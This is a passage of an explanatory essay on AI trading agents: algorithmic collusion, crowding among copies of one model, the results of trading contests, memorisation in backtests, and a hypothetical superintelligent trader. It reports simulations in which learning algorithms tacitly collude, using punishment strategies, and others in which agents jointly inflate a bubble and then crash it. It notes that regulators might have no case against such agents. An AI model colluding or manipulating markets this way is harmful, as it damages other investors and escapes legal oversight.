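Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and every 1,000 shares that speculators buy raise the price by $1. A lone speculator would buy 6,000 shares and make $36,000. Two competing speculators would buy 4,000 each, push the price up by $8 and make $16,000 each. If both bought only 3,000, they would make $18,000 each. But either could then cheat by buying 4,500, making $20,250 and leaving the other with $13,500.

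Humans generally need to talk to each other to sustain an arrangement like this. In the simulations, Q-learning algorithms reached one without messages, an agreement or instructions to cooperate. They did so in two ways, depending on the amount of noise trading.

In calm markets, the algorithms learned to punish cheating. Each could see the previous round's price and the asset's true value in that round. If the price had moved further than restrained trading would explain, they all traded aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. They learned this by trial and error. Aggressive trading scored well at first, while the other algorithms were still acting at random, but its scores fell once they all did it. By experimenting occasionally, they then found that holding back earned more after rounds in which the price had moved only moderately.

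This works only if traders can tell from the price who has cheated, so there must be little noise trading. There must also be many investors who respond to the price but ignore news about the asset. Without these investors, informed traders have to be so cautious that the price reveals too little about what each trader did.

In noisy markets, the algorithms avoided aggressive trading by mistake. When a strategy had bad luck, its score dropped and the algorithm rarely tried it again, so the score stayed too low. Good luck didn't cause the same lasting error, because the algorithm kept using the strategy and later results corrected its score. Aggressive strategies have more variable results, so the algorithms wrongly abandoned more of them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity", and they use "artificial intelligence" for the kind of restraint that relies on punishment.

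Superintelligent agents would probably notice such a mistake and correct it. An earlier version of the paper says that one speculator with a superior algorithm could start a race that leaves everyone with minimal profits, but calls this improbable because all of them would lose. The simulated speculators all used the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes collusion easier. Punishment is more likely to survive among very capable agents, since punishing can be rational for each of them. They might also coordinate openly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which language-model sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. It adds that most such evidence comes from simulated markets.

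Collusion could also take a more damaging form. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes follow-up simulations with algorithms that plan ahead. The algorithms learned to inflate a bubble by buying together and then to sell out together, which caused a crash.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the speculators made no agreement. The label doesn't change their profits, but whether they had an agreement matters in law. According to Dou, Goldstein and Ji, antitrust enforcement relies on evidence of communication or shared intent, so regulators might have no case against agents that had learned restraint separately.

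However well the agents cooperate, together they can't make more than one agent would make alone. With the same $12 mispricing and the same effect of purchases on the price, the profits are:

| Number of agents | Each, if they compete | Each, if they collude perfectly | All together, if they compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| 2 | $16,000 | $18,000 | $32,000 |
| 5 | $4,000 | $7,200 | $20,000 |
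| 10 | $1,190 | $3,600 | $11,900 |
| 100 | $14 | $360 | $1,400 |

Colluding gains two agents little and would gain a hundred a great deal, but Dou, Goldstein and Ji find that collusion weakens as the number of speculators grows. The right-hand column is therefore the better guide when there are many agents.

### Copies that crowd onto the same side

Copies of one model may hurt each other's profits more than ordinary competitors would, because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. Chong, Khor and Ismady tested this in *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) with the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides. Each round, players on the less crowded side win a point and the others lose one. The test used 11 players, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest running the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

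A single copy of the stronger model scored 0.11 points per round more than the weaker ones, though it still lost points overall. With two or three copies, the advantage disappeared. With six, the stronger model did 0.33 points worse, since six players who act together are always the majority. Chong and colleagues ran each set-up only one to three times, and the single copy's advantage is smaller than its margin of error. The evidence that crowding hurts is stronger. Giving every player a private random number, which they could have used to make different choices, didn't restore the advantage.

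Using different models doesn't guarantee different trades. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out that two funds with quite different types of model can still buy the same shares after good news, because both use similar data and pursue similar goals. The number of models is also a poor guide to diversity because the same traders may act alike or differently depending on how an announcement is worded. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), 15 simulated traders from three model families read about a company's financing. Compared with a plain factual version, the original wording raised the share of Qwen agents that traded by 48 percentage points and lowered the share of Llama agents that did so by 61.

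Crowding also shortens the life of each discovery. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model the time it takes for a trading signal to lose half its value as

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the rate at which the signal fades by itself and δ is the extra decay caused by AI traders. With θ at 0.012 per month and no AI, the half-life is 58 months. If 70% of investment institutions use AI and their signals are fairly similar, it drops to about 18 months, which would cut the total profit from a discovery by roughly two thirds. If every institution uses the same kind of AI, the net profit is zero. Meng and Chen support the model with simulations adjusted to resemble real data, so 18 months is an illustration more than a measurement.

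A superintelligent agent could avoid some competition from other traders by looking for trades that ordinary models miss. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) recommends checking, before trading on a signal, how much of it an off-the-shelf model could recover from public data. If the model could recover nearly all of it, many other traders probably have the signal already.

The superintelligent agent could also profit from other traders' mistakes. In August 2007, in what traders call the Quant Quake, many funds with similar borrowed positions had to sell at once and lost money together. AI traders might also sell together. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated 1,500 AI agents trading one share, and they crashed its price in every run. Robinhood reported about 100 times as many AI-run trading accounts in September 2026. If such traders crashed a share's price, the superintelligent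 agent could buy from them at the low price, provided it had cash in reserve and a different view of the share's value.

### One agent with a lead, or many at once

An agent far ahead of everyone else would be in the top row of the table of profits. Dealers would still widen their spreads and rivals would still copy any trade they recognised, but nobody would compete for the discoveries only it could make. If many comparable agents appeared within months of each other, most would be in the lower rows, unless they had data the others lacked.

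The model releases of 2026 suggest that the second situation is more likely. In late October, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among the models it had tested. Three weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which ranked third behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap in trading skill may be even smaller. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 416 recorded trading situations and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions.

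Releases don't show what labs keep to themselves, though, and Mollick predicts secrecy. A lab could hide a much better model for months, and its lead might grow if the model sped up its own research. A lead in trading could also outlast a lead in AI, because a rival with an equally good model would still need data and accounts, and would want to test the model before trusting it with billions of dollars. A lead of a few weeks seems typical for released models. Several months is plausible for a hidden one. A year or more is possible, but the 2026 pattern gives little reason to expect it.

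Unless its lead is long, the agent needs a lot of starting capital to get very rich before its competitors arrive. At the forum commenter's 2% a day, a three-month lead multiplies its money by about 3.5, turning $10,000 into $35,000 and $10 million into $35 million. An agent with $1 billion from a lab or a trading firm would gain $2.5 billion if price impact didn't limit its profits, or at most $630 million if it couldn't make more than $10 million a day. With a full year's lead, even $10 million would become almost $1.5 billion without such a limit.

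## What AI traders have earned so far

In public tests where general AI models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Qwen chose their own trades, most of the models lost money. Firms like Jane Street trade by computer and earn billions, but people design and supervise their programs.

### Contests with real money

The start-up Nof1 runs the best-known test, Alpha Arena. In October 2025 it gave six leading models $10,000 each and let them trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days without human help. The models received prices and order-book data but no news, and could take positions worth up to 20 times their capital. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the aim was to find out whether a language model could trade systematically "with minimal guidance".

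In the Alpha Arena trading test, Alibaba's Qwen gained 22% and DeepSeek gained 5%, while the four American models lost between 31% and 63%, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports Claude's loss as 42% instead of 31%, but the six models together lost nearly 30% of their money on both sets of figures. The test had no benchmark, such as the return from holding bitcoin.

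After nine days, Qwen and DeepSeek had each more than doubled their money. Ross writes in *Zero alpha* that random trading could well have produced the same result. Both models lost most of their gains the following week.

In the second round, eight models spent two weeks trading tokens that track US technology shares. Each model entered four contests with different instructions and started each contest with $10,000. The 32 entries together lost about a third of their capital, and only six made a profit, according to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 12% across all four contests and 35% in the one that let it see its rivals' results. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, the winner of the first round, made 1,418.

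HKU Business School in Hong Kong ran a similar test in currency markets. Qwen came first again, with a gain of 9.9%, but DeepSeek lost 15.1%. Models that traded more or took more risk didn't reliably earn more.

The table also includes a test on the prediction market Kalshi, and two groups of agents that ordinary users set up on a platform run by Barton and colleagues.

| Test | Money | Length | Result after costs |
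|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first round (2025) | $10,000 of real money for each of 6 models | 17 days | Between +22% and −63% |
| Alpha Arena, second round (2025) | $10,000 of real money for each of 32 entries | 2 weeks | 6 of 32 in profit, about −33% overall |
| Kalshi (2026) | $10,000 of real money for each of 6 models | 57 days | Between −16% and −31% |
| Barton and colleagues, first group (2026) | Real cryptocurrency in 3,505 users' accounts | 21 days | 16% in profit, median loss about 51% |
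| Barton and colleagues, second group (2026) | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000 | 1 week in August | 15% in profit, against 53% of amateur traders |

The blog Flat Circle compared 11 AI trading contests. Every one had at least one model that made money, but the median model made money in only two.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

If six traders in a contest have no skill, trade independently and pay no costs, the chance that at least one makes a profit is about 98%.

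A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Even then, the trader has only a 50% chance of measuring a t-statistic of at least 2, because luck is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. The trader needs about eight years for an 80% chance.

| Length of test | No skill | Sharpe ratio 1 | Sharpe ratio 3 | Sharpe ratio 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 2% | 4% | 9% | 89% |
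| 3 months | 2% | 7% | 31% | almost 100% |
| 1 year | 2% | 16% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 4 years | 2% | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 8 years | 2% | 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Each percentage is the chance that a trader's results end up more than two standard errors above zero. A 17-day contest can hardly distinguish a very good investor from someone guessing. It would probably detect a trader with a ratio of 15, which Robert Mercer's win rate would give on a million independent bets a year. None of the models came close to that ratio.

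Luck explains the winners better than it explains how many models lost. If the models had guessed at random and trading were free, about 16 of the 32 entries in Alpha Arena's second round would have made a profit, but only six did. All the entries traded the same few assets in the same two weeks, so a bad two weeks for those assets could have hurt most of them. Frequent trading also runs up costs, and large bets without an edge usually shrink an account.

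### Why past prices mislead

Live tests take years, so many researchers let models trade on past prices. But a model whose training data covers the period may remember what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

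A trader who really was right 75% of the time on even-money bets could use Kelly's rule to grow their money by an average of 14% per bet. An ordinary model can therefore look like a superhuman trader just by remembering the outcomes it is tested on.

The timing of news causes a similar problem. Wang tested a rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports good results and sells it short after bad ones. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 32 basis points per trade. But many of the headlines came out after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices set before the news. When it traded at the next morning's opening price instead, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

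Wang then built a test that avoids both problems as far as possible. Six models from four companies each managed a simulated $100,000, choosing among 56 large US shares about once a week. They received each headline only after its publication, and in half of the set-ups Wang hid the names and dates. Over most of 2026, the models' average returns in the hidden-name runs ranged from −0.6% to 8.1% after costs, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule returned 19%.

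The models trailed the index partly because they held so much cash, so Wang also measured what they earned beyond the returns from holding the market and popular types of share. Over 91 runs in three periods, this excess return averaged −2.3% a year, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The trades did about as well as buying or selling a random share from the same industry on the same day. In another experiment, two of the models earned as much without headlines as with them.

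Wang's results are stronger evidence than the contests because they cover far more trading, but they come from small and mid-sized models, not the most capable ones. A single run of each model is also not enough to rank them. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was 8.7 points.

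A test by researchers at Tsinghua University in China produced a more favourable result. According to Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, they disguised the shares and let models trade them on data from January 2024 to April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%, against 36.9% for the main index, but another model, Kimi, lost 24.2%. According to Wang, the researchers found that most of what the models earned came from holding the market and particular types of share. Qwen's lead may therefore have come from holding the right types in that period, which is hard to distinguish from luck.

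Trading costs can also remove much of a small edge. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several AI agents act as analyst, trader and risk manager. The reproduction's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. Confirming a ratio of 0.22 would take about 83 years of trading.

### What funds use the models for

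Hedge funds and banks have been using language models for years, mainly to assist their staff. According to ThinkAdvisor, quantitative firms use them to read news, hedge funds to draft memos and banks to detect fraud, but people still approve trades made with real money. Sina reports that Chinese brokers and asset managers likewise use models to extract information and write reports, while people and conventional programs decide what to trade.

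There is little public evidence on how much language models add to trading returns. The closest figure comes from Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund driven by language models. In its own test, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. That is promising, but a correct prediction earns money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it, and the firm has an interest in reporting good results.

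Situational Awareness, the hedge fund whose 439% gain in half a year Brown attributed to luck, is an even less reliable guide. Duprey (2026), in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, reports that the fund spends $18 million a year on Claude, Anthropic's model. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year by the end of September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). These results come mostly from leveraged bets on AI companies by a fund that people run, so they provide little evidence of Claude's ability to trade.

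Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and that they need sophisticated software and a data platform around them. His company is building a system for amateurs who want AI trading agents, so he benefits if people believe this. Wang, who has no such product but publishes a benchmark, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. The models followed instructions reliably. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its shareholdings by about 30 percentage points when told to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets. Wang therefore advises builders to supply their own data or trading signals and let the model carry out the plan.

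Professional traders told Risk.net in November 2026 that autonomous agents were still far from replacing them. They cited the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). The traders have jobs to protect, and neither reason is about whether an AI could find profitable trades. Relationships matter when a fund wants a dealer to take on a large block of bonds, but not when it places an anonymous order on a stock exchange.

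The public record may also miss successes. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge, but that when one does, "you will not hear about it for a while". Like Mollick, he expects anyone with a working system to keep quiet. People are less secretive about failed systems, so the public results are probably worse than the results of all systems.

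### People who hand money to AI agents

Brokers have begun to let customers connect AI assistants to their accounts. In August 2026 Scalable Capital, a German bank with more than a million customers, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) explains that customers must approve each trade. Their results will therefore depend on their own judgment as well as the AI's.

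Barton and colleagues have published the largest record of agents that trade without such approval. In early 2026, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and a Qwen model traded 12 "memecoins" (tokens that people buy mostly for fun or speculation) in each account. After three weeks, the median account had lost about half its value. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and selling with the whole account ten times would have used up 37% of it even if prices hadn't moved.

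Many agents also made the same trades at the same time. In one hour, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token. Users who gave precise numerical instructions made a profit about four times as often as the typical user, though this may be because they knew more about trading.

The platform's second group of agents traded cryptocurrency futures from June 2026, mostly in simulated accounts. They won 41% of their trades over four days in August, while a comparison group of amateur traders on the same exchange won 50%. The simulation left out some costs, so real accounts would probably have done worse. Barton and colleagues run the platform and benefit from attracting users, so their report that the agents lost money is more credible.

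Many of the losses came from poorly sized bets. The agents typically chose five times leverage both in calm markets and in markets nearly six times as volatile, although Kelly's rule calls for smaller positions when volatility rises. The same weakness appeared in Elm Wealth's trading game, which used old front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude beat human players in 76% of about 200 sessions and ChatGPT in 63%, though the models may have memorized what happened on some of the days, since the front pages were real. But the models' average positions in shares were between seven and twelve times their capital, and at twelve times, a fall of just over 8% wipes out the account.

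Running an agent costs money too. The system in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) spent about $4.40 per trading day on AI models while it managed a simulated $100,000. That is 1.1% of the account a year, but the same spending would be 11% of a $10,000 account. Stronger models can cost far more. Claude Fable 5 cost 49 cents per trading situation and Qwen 3.7 Plus cost two cents in the replay where Barton and colleagues found no measurable difference between leading models.

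### Forecasting contests and market prices

AI models have done much better at forecasting. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

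A trader has to beat the market price, however, which is a different test from matching professional forecasters. If an event has a 60% chance of happening and a "yes" share costs 60 cents, a forecaster who says 60% gets an excellent score but can't make any money. If an agent bets on many events using Kelly's rule and pays no costs, its money grows per bet by

average of ln(p/m)

where p is the probability that the agent gave to the outcome that happened, and m is the market's price for that outcome. The professional forecasters don't appear in the formula.

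Suppose an event has a 66% chance of happening and the agent estimates 70%. If the market price is 60 cents, the agent's estimate is closer to the truth than the price is, and its money grows by about 0.4% per bet in the long run. If the price is 64 cents, the agent loses about 0.3% per bet with the same estimate. It is still right to buy, but it bets too much because it thinks its advantage is three times as large as it is.

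*LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that many models gave well-calibrated probabilities and earned promising returns on prediction markets, but took in new information more slowly than the market when a question was close to being settled. On Kalshi, six leading models lost an average of about 23% in 57 days of trading with real money. The same models lost only about 1% on Polymarket. The accuracy of a model's first forecast affected its profits, but the amount of research it did had no visible effect.

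### From current models to a superintelligent agent

Among current models, general ability is a poor guide to trading results, which weakens the case for expecting a superintelligent agent to trade well just because it would be far more capable. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models manage simulated portfolios of US shares and Polymarket bets at live prices for 50 days. The models that people rate most highly in everyday use weren't the best traders. HKU also found that the models with the best reasoning scores didn't necessarily earn the most.

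Two explanations for this are more likely than that intelligence doesn't help in markets. The tests may be too short to reveal a modest difference in skill, as the 5.2-point gap between identical models in Wang's study suggests. Or all the models may still lack the skill to cover their trading costs. If a round trip costs 10 basis points, a model with an edge of 5 basis points loses money, as does a model with no edge. Doubling its edge only lets it break even. Doubling it again, to 20 basis points, leaves a profit of 10 after costs, and doubling it once more leaves 30. The most a trader can earn is proportional to the cube of the edge after costs, so that last doubling multiplies the maximum profit by 27. Forecasts could therefore improve a great deal before trading results did, and profits could then rise very quickly.

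Better discipline alone would probably not make a trading agent profitable. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result of their second group of agents by 39 basis points per position. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the agents profitable. A superintelligent agent would also need better forecasts or information that other traders lacked.

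Most of the tests gave the models few resources. Jim Moran of the Flat Circle blog expects the same agents to do better inside a leading hedge fund, where they would have proprietary research and faster trading. The models in Alpha Arena's first round are also more than a year old, and in about that time the best bots caught up with professional forecasters. Nof1 is planning another season in which models can search the web, use more data and think for longer. A season of only a few weeks would be too short to reveal a moderate edge, though it could reveal an enormous one.
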